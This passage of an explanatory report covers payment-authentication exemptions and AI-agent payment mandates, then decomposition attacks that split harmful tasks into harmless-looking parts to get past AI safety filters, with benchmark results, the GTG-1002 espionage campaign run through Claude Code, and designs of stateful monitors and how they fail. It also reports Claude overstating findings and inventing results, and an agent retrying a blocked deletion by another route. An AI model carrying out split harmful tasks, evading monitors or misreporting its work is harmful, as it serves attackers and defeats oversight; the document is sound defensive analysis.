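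That category made up 26% of remote card payments without authentication in 2024. The EBA and ECB think the figure is still too high after earlier guidance on which payments fall outside the rules, and want further investigation into whether providers are applying the rules correctly. Any payments placed there by mistake avoid both authentication and the conditions attached to a proper exemption. Moving a payment into the wrong category can defeat a tiered check even when every category has sensible rules.

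A cap's effect can also depend on the setting. Contactless card payments have a higher cap than remote ones (€50 rather than €30), yet their fraud rate rounds to 0.00%. A likely reason is that a thief needs the physical card or phone to pay contactlessly, whereas criminals can steal and test card numbers in bulk. The size of a payment is a poor guide to how easily someone can repeat the theft.

### Do fraudsters aim for the exemptions?

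The rates alone don't show that fraudsters choose payments because they are exempt. Remote payments were already attractive targets, and stolen card details are easiest to use online. Fraudsters might also keep payments small so the cardholder won't notice, or to test whether a card number works, whatever the authentication rules are.

The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, more than twice the average of €36 for all card payments. This suggests that thieves don't simply keep below the €30 or €50 limits, but an average can hide such a pattern, since nine frauds of €20 and one of €580 also average €76. An unusual number of fraudulent payments just below a limit would be better evidence that thieves try to stay under it, especially if those amounts shifted when the limit changed.

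Fraudsters could also target the risk-score exemption, which covers larger payments. It accounted for 29% of remote card payments without authentication in 2024, more than any other exemption. Its fraud rate of 0.08% could mean that the scores make up for the missing check, or that authentication would have reduced fraud even further. A low rate for cards also doesn't guarantee a low rate for other payment types. For e-money, such as balances in some online wallets, the rate under the same exemption was 0.142%, about seven times the rate for remote e-money payments overall.

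Comparing fraud rates for authenticated and exempt payments can't show whether authentication prevents fraud, because providers don't choose at random which payments to authenticate. Authenticated card payments had lower fraud rates than exempt ones, but authenticated credit transfers had higher rates. If these differences were due to authentication, it would have to be causing fraud in credit transfers.

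The EBA and ECB attribute the transfer figures to the different kinds of transfers in each group. Providers usually authenticate larger or riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. For example, if authentication halved the fraud rate on transfers to strangers from 0.004% to 0.002%, and exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts had a rate of 0.0002%, the authenticated group would still have ten times the fraud rate of the exempt group.

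Authentication also does little against a fraudster who tricks the account holder into making the payment, because the real account holder can pass the identity check. This kind of manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. In contrast, fraudsters issued the payment order themselves in more than 90% of card fraud by value.

For cards, selection biases the comparison in both directions. Risk scores and contactless payments put many safe payments in the group without authentication, which makes authentication look less useful than it is. That group may also include unusually risky payments to firms outside the area, which would make authentication look more useful than it is, although fraud was also higher without authentication among payments within the area. A provider could measure the effect more reliably by authenticating a random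 sample of otherwise exempt payments and comparing fraud in that sample with fraud in the remaining exempt payments.

The fraud figures do support the narrower conclusion that a provider shouldn't treat "low-value" or "trusted" as a fixed level of risk, because exemptions with similar convenience for customers can have very different fraud rates. The fraud rate on remote card payments to trusted payees fell from 0.19% in the second half of 2022 to 0.02% two years later. The report also warns that three years of data is too little for firm conclusions about trends, and that some providers have submitted incomplete or misclassified data.

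### Britain drops the fixed contactless limits

The UK kept the EU's authentication rules after leaving the EU but later raised the contactless limits. Each payment could be up to £100, with up to £300 or five payments allowed before authentication. Under the five-payment limit, a thief could therefore spend £500.

Those limits stopped applying on 19 March 2026, when the *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority replaced them. A provider can now skip authentication for a contactless payment if it identifies the payment as low-risk and monitors payments for fraud.

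The new contactless rule resembles the risk-score exemption for remote payments, but it lacks three safeguards that the remote exemption still has: a maximum payment, a maximum fraud rate and a requirement to stop using the exemption after two quarters above that rate. A provider can keep a £100 contactless limit, but the authentication rules no longer require any particular limit.

Risk-based judgement could catch some theft sooner than a payment counter. If a thief took a stolen card to another city and bought a £90 pair of headphones, the provider could ask for authentication immediately, whereas the old rules would have allowed that purchase and several more like it. An owner who buys lunch at the same café every day might rarely have to enter a PIN.

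A score can miss a thief whose purchases look like the owner's. The counter in the old rule would have stopped these payments after a known amount, however ordinary they looked. With only a score, the loss depends on how long the thief can continue without looking unusual. A provider could use both, with the score triggering early checks and a counter setting an upper limit.

Providers recorded the EU's very low contactless fraud rate with the limits in place, so although the rate suggests there is room to relax the rules, it can't show what will happen without them. The UK's first full year under the new rule won't end until March 2027.

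### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The EU has kept its fixed contactless limits, but it is changing the law that they are based on. In June 2023, the Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation to replace most of the current directive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The 2018 exemptions stay in place until the new rules begin to apply.

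The Commission's proposal kept strong authentication and left the details of exemptions to new technical standards, which the EBA would draft. The caps could therefore change without renegotiating the main law. The proposal also stated that a payer bears no loss when either provider uses an exemption, unless the payer acted fraudulently. That would put into law what now depends partly on an unofficial opinion.

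Other parts of the proposal address fraud that authentication misses. For example, a customer tricked by someone pretending to be their bank could claim a refund even after approving the payment. This matters for exemptions because providers that had to pay for more authenticated fraud would have less reason to treat a completed identity check as the end of their responsibility.

### Purchases by AI agents

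Authentication is harder when an AI agent shops for someone, because the user may not be there to confirm the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard announced in September 2025, handles this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has approved. Shops and payment firms can check these records.

If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. When the conditions are met, the agent can complete the purchase without asking again. For example, a user might allow an agent to buy concert tickets for up to €120 as soon as they go on sale.

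The signature shows that the user approved those conditions and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the agent chose well within them. A misleading web page might lead the agent to pay €119 for tickets that another site sells for €60, and the purchase would still satisfy the mandate.

A price cap also needs a counter, for the same reason as the €30 payment limit. If the €120 limit applied to each purchase and the mandate didn't limit the number of purchases, an agent could spend up to €1,200 in ten purchases. An agent can buy much faster than a person would, so its owner has less time to notice. A total budget, or a mandate that expires after one purchase, would remove the problem.

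The 2018 regulation doesn't mention AI agents, but its rules for authenticating remote payments fit a cart mandate better than an intent mandate. The payer must know the amount and the payee, and the authentication code is valid only for that amount and that payee. A cart mandate can contain both details, but an intent mandate for "up to €120, from any seller" contains neither the final amount nor the payee, so signing it wouldn't by itself meet this requirement for the later purchase.

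One of the exemptions might cover the purchase instead. A €25 purchase could qualify as low-value, and a larger one could qualify as low-risk if the provider's risk score were low enough. But an agent that buys at unusual hours from an unfamiliar device may look like the behaviour those scores are designed to detect. The user could also add a shop to their list of trusted payees, but the agent could then buy there repeatedly with no legal limit on the amount.

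The regulation also allows one authentication for a batch of payments if the code is tied to the total amount and the named payees. This could suit an agent buying a week's groceries from three known shops for €140, but not one whose job is to find the cheapest seller.

Payments started by the merchant don't need authentication each time if the payer authenticated when setting up the mandate, so payment firms might prefer to treat an agent's purchases this way. But the EBA and ECB say that the payer starts an ordinary card payment through the merchant, so a provider can't treat it as outside the authentication rules. An agent buying on its owner's instructions looks more like an ordinary card payment than like a merchant collecting a subscription. Merchant-started card payments also had a fraud rate of 0.12% in late 2024, so this route would put agents in a category with more fraud than remote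 card payments in general.

If a purchase goes wrong, much depends on whether the owner authorised it. The EBA and ECB acknowledge that authentication doesn't automatically prove authorisation. A signed mandate would be good evidence that the owner allowed some purchase, but the parties could still dispute whether it covered a purchase that an attacker had steered the agent into making.

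## Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts

Payment counters work because the total spent on a card since its owner last authenticated is the most a thief can have taken. The harm from several requests to an AI system isn't always the sum of the harm from each. Two answers can each be harmless but do damage together, and a running total of their individual scores wouldn't reveal it. AI researchers call attacks that exploit this "decomposition attacks."

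### What a threshold on each request guarantees

Suppose a check allows every request whose stakes score is below a threshold t, and scores each request on its own. If someone makes n requests and all of them pass, the check guarantees that

s(x_1) < t, s(x_2) < t, …, s(x_n) < t.

It guarantees nothing about H(x_1, …, x_n), the harm the whole set can do, even if every score is perfectly accurate.

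The size of the gap depends on how the harms combine. Harm is additive if the parts do as much harm together as they would do separately in total. In that case, if the score measures harm, n allowed requests, each scoring below t, do less than n·t harm in total. Harm is complementary if the parts do more harm together than they would do separately in total. In the extreme case, each part is harmless alone but the set can do any amount of harm.

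Splitting an invoice to avoid a check is an example of additive harm. Suppose an office manager can approve invoices under €1,000 alone, but larger ones need a second signature. To buy €12,000 of furniture without asking anyone, she has the supplier bill her in 13 instalments of about €923. If the limit were lowered to €500, she could use 25 instalments instead. A limit on the total she can approve per supplier would stop her.

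Working out a confidential salary from permitted averages is an example of complementary harm. Suppose a company lets its staff look up the average salary of any group of five or more people. A team of ten earns €50,000 on average, and the team without its newest member earns €48,000 on average. The newest member's salary is therefore €500,000 − €432,000 = €68,000. Both lookups follow the rule, and neither average reveals the salary on its own.

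Counting the questions wouldn't help much here, because two are enough to work out the salary. Even a limit of one question per person would fail if the annual report had already published the ten-person average. To protect the salary, the company has to consider what the answers reveal together, including answers people already have.

### Why filtering single answers can't rule out recombination

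Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined whether a filter on a model's outputs could ever guarantee safety. They define a filter as a function f that allows only texts in a permitted set P:

f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′,

where x′ is a substitute from P, such as a refusal. A forbidden text w can often be written as

w = S(e_1, …, e_n),

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. In the salary example, the pieces are the two averages and S is the arithmetic. If a user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can confirm that each belongs to P, but it has no access to S or to the other pieces.

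In the paper's extreme case, the filter allows only two different answers. A user can still extract information one bit at a time, as in the game twenty questions, where twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one number from a million. So if the model follows instructions exactly and nothing blocks the questions, an output filter that allows more than one answer can't rule out recombination.

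A second result concerns encoded answers. If a model can write in a code that the user can read and the provider can't, any permitted text might encode a forbidden one. A filter that had to treat both versions alike would have to allow everything or nothing. This result assumes that the filter checks only the output, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's exchange classifier, which also reads the conversation. However, a user could still get around that classifier by requesting the parts of a harmful task in separate conversations and combining the answers.

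These results concern guarantees and don't measure how often an attack would succeed. For instance, any text can be split into letters, which every useful filter has to allow, but a person who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. Recombination helps only someone who knows how the pieces fit together but lacks the pieces, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a strong assumption.

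A provider could get a guarantee by fixing a list of permitted questions and answers and checking every combination. But 1,000 answers form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, and a model limited to that list would be little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and reducing the risk with access controls and user monitoring.

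### Measuring what a set of answers reveals

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns instead of asking whether each answer is permitted. Let p0 be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p1 the probability afterwards. The leakage is

L = p1 · log(p1 / p0).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the formula multiplies by p1, which is still low when the attacker has almost no idea of the answer.

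The paper then averages the leakage over all the responses a model might give to a set of k questions. Only forbidden conclusions count, so answers that leave an attacker confident in a harmless conclusion aren't a breach.

A filter meets the paper's safety standard if this expected leakage is at most ε for any k questions and for every starting belief in a specified set. Checking every combination of questions is impractical, so the paper derives a limit from single answers. If each answer alone leaks at most ε, then

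total expected leakage ≤ k·ε + D,

where D measures how strongly the answers depend on one another, given what the attacker already believes. If D is zero and ε is 0.02, a hundred answers could leak up to 2.0, slightly more than the rise from 10% to 90%. To keep the total below 0.02, each answer could leak only 0.0002. These are upper limits, and actual leakage may be much lower.

D accounts for complementary harm. In the salary example, each average alone reveals little about the newcomer's pay, so k·ε is small. But once the newcomer's salary is fixed, each average determines the other, which makes D large. The limit therefore guarantees very little, even though each answer is nearly harmless by itself. The paper suggests that D could be zero when every answer is a fixed function of the same underlying fact.

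To use this standard, a provider has to specify the forbidden questions and answers, describe what attackers might already believe, and limit the number of questions. All three are difficult for a general-purpose chatbot. The limit k has to cover every conversation and account an attacker uses; otherwise, someone with ten accounts could get ten times the intended allowance.

### What honest users lose

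Privacy researchers faced the same problem with published statistics. Removing names from a dataset didn't protect people, because others could identify them by combining the dataset with other information. One solution was differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise so that no individual's data has much effect on the result.

Suppose the company shifts each average salary by a random amount of up to €500. Each average is still within about 1% of the truth, but the newcomer's inferred salary could be wrong by up to €9,500. Anyone who could ask the same question many times, with a new random shift each time, could average out the shifts, so the protection still depends on limiting k.

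For language models, Glukhov and colleagues analyse a similar method called randomised response, in which a system sometimes gives a random answer instead of the true one. Honest users receive those random answers too. The paper also proves a more general limit on what an honest user can learn from one answer:

information gained ≤ ε + U + G.

Here U is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the answer to the forbidden question were known. G is the information that makes an attacker more confident in permitted conclusions. The limit must hold for every forbidden question and every starting belief, so the combination that gives the strictest limit applies.

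Suppose a pension clerk needs the newcomer's salary to check a contribution. The forbidden answer completely settles the clerk's question, so U is zero, and a filter that hides the salary from a curious colleague also mostly hides it from the clerk. If a manager wants the team's total pay, knowing one salary leaves most of that total uncertain, so U is large and a useful answer is possible.

The theorem assumes that the filter treats all users alike. If the company can verify who is asking, it can answer the clerk and refuse the colleague.

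Glukhov and colleagues also tested splitting on 744 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, all of which safety filters flagged in their original form. Small models that asked a larger model related questions gained more information than a standard jailbreaking method did, and triggered the filters less often. However, the experts who created the original question set hadn't considered the questions explicitly dangerous, and choosing the right option in a test is very different from being able to cause harm.

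### Combining models from different companies

An attacker can also divide a task between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that refused harmful work with weaker models that usually complied but often couldn't do the work.

One experiment used 300 tasks that asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, succeeded 2.0% of the time, or 3.3% when it split the task into parts and handled them all itself. Together, the two models succeeded 42.7% of the time. Splitting alone raised Llama's success rate only slightly, so most of the pair's gain came from adding the second model.

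The gain was smaller when the weaker model could already do some of the work. Mistral 7B succeeded 24.3% of the time alone and 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus.

One language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, and all the models are now well out of date. Jones and colleagues also point out that combining models helps only attackers with limited abilities, because someone who can already write the code gains nothing. But their central point doesn't depend on the exact figures. The capable model did only harmless work, so training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably wouldn't have prevented the misuse. Its developer also couldn't have seen what the other model did with that work.

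### Two benchmarks of split tasks

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) introduced DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking parts. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 87% of the time on average, but measuring how much splitting contributes requires comparing this rate with the rate for the undivided tasks.

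In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) made that comparison on newer models. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents work in a test environment with databases, code repositories, cloud storage and a messaging system.

Kothamasu and colleagues designed each task to be harmful as a whole, to need several connected steps, to consist of parts that look harmless alone, and to be too hard as a whole for a weak model without safety training. To check that the tasks were hard enough, they gave them undivided to a small Llama model whose refusals had been removed. The model did not refuse any of the tasks, but it did not complete any either.

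In a test of the third condition, three safety classifiers classified each part separately and labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. The average task has six parts. If each part has an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one flagged part, so checks on single requests could still interrupt some split attacks.

The agents received the parts one at a time, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each one, as if every part came from a different account. Only the changes to files, databases and other services carried over. Six of the seven agents gave similar results, while Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, refused much less from the start:

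| Result | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Tasks refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Tasks fully completed, six agents | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Tasks fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

If an agent refused any one part, the whole split task counted as refused. The six agents include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the weakness isn't confined to old or small models. The larger models ran each task only once, so their completion rates have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The margin could be wider, because many tasks share a template and may succeed or fail together.

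Safety refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of the failures on split tasks. In the other cases, the agent attempted the task but made a mistake. More capable agents might therefore complete more of these attacks, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

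Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

The group's software kept track of the overall attack and presented the work to Claude as separate technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

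The campaign doesn't show how much splitting achieved by itself, because the operators also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said Claude was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. A false identity can make even an undivided request look acceptable, so the two methods may have depended on each other.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

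Anthropic eventually detected the operation through its sustained activity. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent ten days mapping its extent and banned accounts as it found them. Splitting the work had made individual tasks look ordinary, but it couldn't hide the volume of work on one company's service. A slower attack, or one spread across several companies, would leave a weaker pattern, and Anthropic can report only the attacks it detects.

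Criminals have since used similar methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports on research that the security company Cisco Talos published in August 2026. Talos recovered records of prompts that criminals gave to coding assistants, including Claude Code and Codex, and found that the criminals had spread malicious projects over several sessions and files.

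### Does splitting take too much skill?

An attacker has to know which parts a task needs and how they fit together, which may exclude people who lack basic knowledge of the subject. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group with its own software.

But software can do much of the planning. In DecompBench, GPT-4o divided the tasks automatically. Running the split version of the whole benchmark took about 36 hours per model, or less than nine minutes per task. The conditions were favourable because Kothamasu and colleagues built the tasks to be divisible and gave GPT-4o information about the systems involved. A real attacker might know much less about the target, and many harmful tasks may be harder to divide.

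Evidence from actual misuse also suggests that attackers need less skill than before. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of what the group had to build itself. The cases were the most notable ones Anthropic found, so they don't show what a typical attacker can do.

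In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration (coordinating the parts of an attack) now distinguished high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill did. Attackers therefore still need some ability, but increasingly the ability to organise work that models carry out.

### How much of the benchmark success is real gain?

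The gain from splitting a task is the attacker's chance of success with splitting minus their chance with the best other method. DecompBench compares splitting with giving a model the undivided task and with using a weak model that never refuses. It doesn't test a person doing the same steps by hand, or a stronger open model without safety training. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7% of the undivided tasks, so some of them didn't need splitting.

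The test environment also gave the agents working access to the company's systems. An outsider would have to break in first, and an employee who already had that access might not need an agent. Nobody was defending the systems during the test, whereas GTG-1002 faced real defences and succeeded against only a few of its targets.

Other features of DecompBench could make the danger look smaller than it is. GPT-4o, which divided the tasks, is much older than the best models now available. It also didn't learn from earlier failures, while a persistent attacker could try again. The benchmark gives strong evidence that an agent that refuses a whole task may still carry out its parts, but its success rates aren't estimates of how often real attacks would work.

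### When the parts are available elsewhere

Refusing to give information does little to stop an attacker who can find it with a search engine. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues can fail to account for this, because their experiment compares an attacker's model before and after it queries a larger one, without first giving the attacker's model a search engine. The objection is weaker for agents, which carry out work as well as provide information. Someone who can read a public guide to managing databases still gains something from an agent that will operate one for hours.

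Public information can also make the remaining parts more sensitive. Once the annual report gives the average salary of all ten team members, anyone who learns the average for the nine besides the newcomer can calculate the newcomer's pay. A provider that ignores what people can find elsewhere may therefore underestimate the harm of the piece it supplies.

Refusing ordinary-looking parts usually costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose one request in a million for a certain part belongs to an attack that would do $1 million of damage. Refusing that part would prevent at most $1 of expected harm per request, so if wrongly refusing an honest user costs $5, the provider should answer.

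If the attacker could find the part elsewhere nine times out of ten, the benefit of refusing would fall to 10 cents. But if the same user's earlier requests raised the probability of an attack to one in 10,000, refusing would prevent $10 of expected harm even with the part so widely available, which is more than the $5 cost of refusing.

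## Monitors that take earlier requests into account

Researchers use the term "stateful monitor" for a check that judges a request together with earlier ones. To run one, a provider must keep some record of a person's earlier requests. The record may cover one conversation, one account or many accounts, and it can be anything from a single number to the full text.

### Keeping a running total

The smallest useful record is a running total of stakes scores. After each request, the monitor calculates

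T_n = s_n + γ·T_(n−1),

where s_n is the new request's score and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old total that carries over. The monitor escalates when T_n reaches a threshold. If γ is 1, nothing fades, and the total works like the €100 counter for card payments.

Take the office manager who can approve invoices under €1,000 alone. Suppose the accounts department keeps a total for each buyer and supplier, lets it fade by 20% a week, and asks for a second signature when it reaches €1,000. If she approves €300 a week, the total goes

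€300, €540, €732, €886, €1,008,

and the fifth invoice triggers the check.

If she approves €190 a week instead, the total levels off at €950 and never triggers the check, although she spends almost €9,900 a year. With fading of only 5% a week, the sixth invoice would trigger it. But in week 35, it would also stop a colleague who buys €60 of coffee a week. At any fading rate, people can spend up to (1 − γ) times the threshold each week indefinitely, which is €200 at 20% fading and €50 at 5%. Without fading, every regular buyer eventually reaches the threshold.

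A running total suits additive harm, such as overspending, because each request adds to the damage. With complementary harm, it can rank an honest user above an attacker. Suppose a monitor escalates any user with three flagged requests. If each part of a six-part attack has an independent 3% chance of being flagged, roughly the rate in DecompBench, the attack reaches three flags about 0.05% of the time. An honest user who makes 100 requests, each with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, reaches three flags about 0.8% of the time, and so is about 15 times as likely to be escalated as the attacker.

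Escalating after a single flag would catch 17% of the attacks, but it would also escalate a third of the honest users. To escalate only 1% of honest users, the false-alarm rate per request would have to fall to 0.01%. In practice, fewer than a third would be affected, but some of them repeatedly, because false alarms cluster. For example, a nurse who often asks about drug doses may trigger many, while most users trigger none.

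### Reading the whole conversation

Another method is to give a language model the whole history and ask what the requests accomplish in combination. In the salary example, each lookup of a team average might get a score of zero, so the running total would stay at zero. A model that reads both lookups could work out that together they reveal the newcomer's pay.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* applies this method to tasks that a user has split into parts. A small language model evaluates each new part with the earlier ones. The paper reports a 93% defence success rate, higher than that of Llama Guard 4 (Meta's safety classifier) or o3-mini (an OpenAI reasoning model). It also reports 90% lower cost and 50% lower latency. These savings must be relative to a heavier monitor, since any monitor costs more than none. Unrelated tasks between the harmful ones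 can make the pattern harder to recognise, but the paper reports that its monitors held up against large numbers of them, even when these were combined with an automated search for weaknesses.

An independent test supports the headline figure. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on conversations built from 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks from the same dataset. A language model played the agent and simulated the results of its tool calls. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations, two of the original paper's prompts caught 94% to 95% of the harmful ones.

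Four of the other set-ups show what the history adds:

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, with no history | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The tasks as a whole, with the full history | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, with the full history | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that a model first selects from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% |

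Access to the history cut the miss rate from about 22% to between 4% and 7%. The monitor without the history still did well, partly because it read the agent's messages instead of the user's requests. In many of these conversations, the agent did something clearly harmful several requests before the last one, so the test is easier than one where every step looks harmless.

The last column counts a flag as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the overall goal. Each figure uses the permitted threshold that gives the best timing, which may differ from the threshold used for the catch rate. Almost all the mistimed flags were too early. An early flag is often a good result in a real attack. The monitor that judged the tasks as a whole usually flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. Allowing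 flags up to four messages early raised the figures by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five set-ups tested.

But early flags can also mean that a monitor is reacting to the subject of a conversation. When Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had yet appeared. They also tested conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Such flags may provide useful information about the user, but there was no longer any harmful action to block.

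A monitor designed to catch splitting can fail against other attacks. The full-history monitor that judged the tasks as a whole did about as well as guessing against prompt injection, where the user's own requests are innocent, with an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of monitor had an AUC of 0.985 when it judged only the agent's actions.

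A 10% false positive rate per conversation would be far too high for a system that blocks whatever it flags, though it could suit the first stage of a cascade. The test also used fixed conversations, with one model writing all the agent's messages, so it doesn't measure how the monitors would perform against someone who adapts to them.

### Keeping only the most suspicious requests

Rereading the history after every message requires much more computation as a conversation grows. If a conversation has 100 messages of equal length, the monitor reads the equivalent of 5,050 messages instead of 100. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the work, but the history of a busy account may still be too long for a model to read at once.

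Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that keeping only a user's latest requests worked when half of the user's requests belonged to an attack, but not when enough harmless requests pushed the attack requests out of the record. They therefore kept up to 30 of each user's requests, choosing those with the highest individual harm scores regardless of age. With every new request, a language model read this list and classified the user as harmful or harmless.

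The harmful and harmless test users asked about similar subjects, but the harmful users sent parts of questions that leading models refuse to answer, while the harmless users sent parts of questions that those models answer. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, the list raised the AUC from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard 3 8B, which had extra training on these attacks, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The benefit seems to depend on the classifier being good at connecting separate pieces of evidence.

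With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of flags were correct. The paper calls the share of wrong flags, 81% to 87%, a false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of harmless users who are flagged.

The share of correct flags stayed in this range even when only one in 4,000 of a harmful user's requests was harmful. Brown and colleagues present this as evidence that the list still works when harmful requests are diluted, but it is weak evidence about very diluted attacks. Users in the main test had at most 400 requests. If the same limit applied here, fewer than one in ten of the "harmful" users would have sent any harmful request, and the monitor could catch 90% of them only by flagging nearly everyone.

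The list also relies on harmful requests looking more suspicious than harmless ones on average. The two salary lookups might not look more suspicious, and 30 slightly odder questions would keep both off the list.

### An inventory of parts

Splitting a task over separate sessions can hide it from a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same split tasks in three ways. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Two models showed no meaningful increase.

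Their monitor keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the parts that each kind of attack needs. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks every listed part that they supplied with a 1. The monitor then combines the sessions:

V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n,

where each v is a row of ones and zeros. It flags the user when V contains a set share of the parts needed for any one attack.

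For the salary, the inventory would have two entries, the team's average with the newcomer and the average without. A session that supplies the first gives (1, 0), and one that supplies the second gives (0, 1). Together they give (1, 1), so the monitor flags the user. Looking up the same average ten times doesn't change these values, nor does asking a hundred unrelated questions. The inventory therefore lets the monitor detect complementary harm even when neither part looks suspicious.

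In a balanced test of 336 scenarios, the inventory caught 75.0% of attacks, a list of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and checking each session separately caught 44.6%. About 95% of the flags were correct with each method. Most of the gain came from having any memory across sessions, since the inventory caught only about five more attacks than the list. But the inventory held up better when Isak and Dressman added 25 copies of one session's messages to each history. Its catch rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the list's fell from 59% to 43%.

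The 95% figure would not hold on a real service, because half the test scenarios were attacks. The figure implies a false-alarm rate of about 3.6% for the inventory. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

An inventory can detect only attacks that somebody has already listed, and it doesn't distinguish a curious colleague from a payroll clerk who needs both averages for work. Because anyone can invent a good reason for a request, Isak and Dressman track what the assistant produced instead of why the user wanted it. They suggest using intent as a separate signal alongside the inventory, which would help the clerk only if the employer could verify the clerk's role.

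### Remembering blocked actions

A record of what a monitor has already refused can be useful when monitoring agents. Claude Code's auto mode counts denials, but a count doesn't show whether the agent is trying to do the same thing again. ClawSentry, a research system from Wang and colleagues, records what each blocked action would have done and to which target. It then describes each new action in the same terms and compares it with the blocked ones.

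Suppose ClawSentry stops an agent from deleting a folder of receipts, and the agent then writes a short program that would empty the same folder. The command is different, but the effect and target are the same. If the new action clearly matches the blocked one, ClawSentry applies the operator's policy for repeated attempts. If the agent has switched tools and the match is uncertain, a model with read-only access investigates.

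This memory covers a single session and depends on an earlier refusal. It doesn't help when a task is split into parts that all pass, because there is no blocked action to compare them with.

### Looking across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a system that finds attacks spread over many accounts by combining a total of suspicion scores with a reading of the requests. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests. A cluster can contain requests from any number of accounts.

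The system keeps the most suspicious distinct requests in each cluster and adds up the k highest scores. If k is 5 and the threshold is 2, five requests that each score 0.45 total 2.25 and trigger a review, although none is alarming alone. One request at 0.6 and four at 0.1 total only 1.0. To trigger a review this way, the cluster also needs a minimum number of requests above a certain score. A single request with a high enough score can also trigger a review. In a review, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they form one attack.

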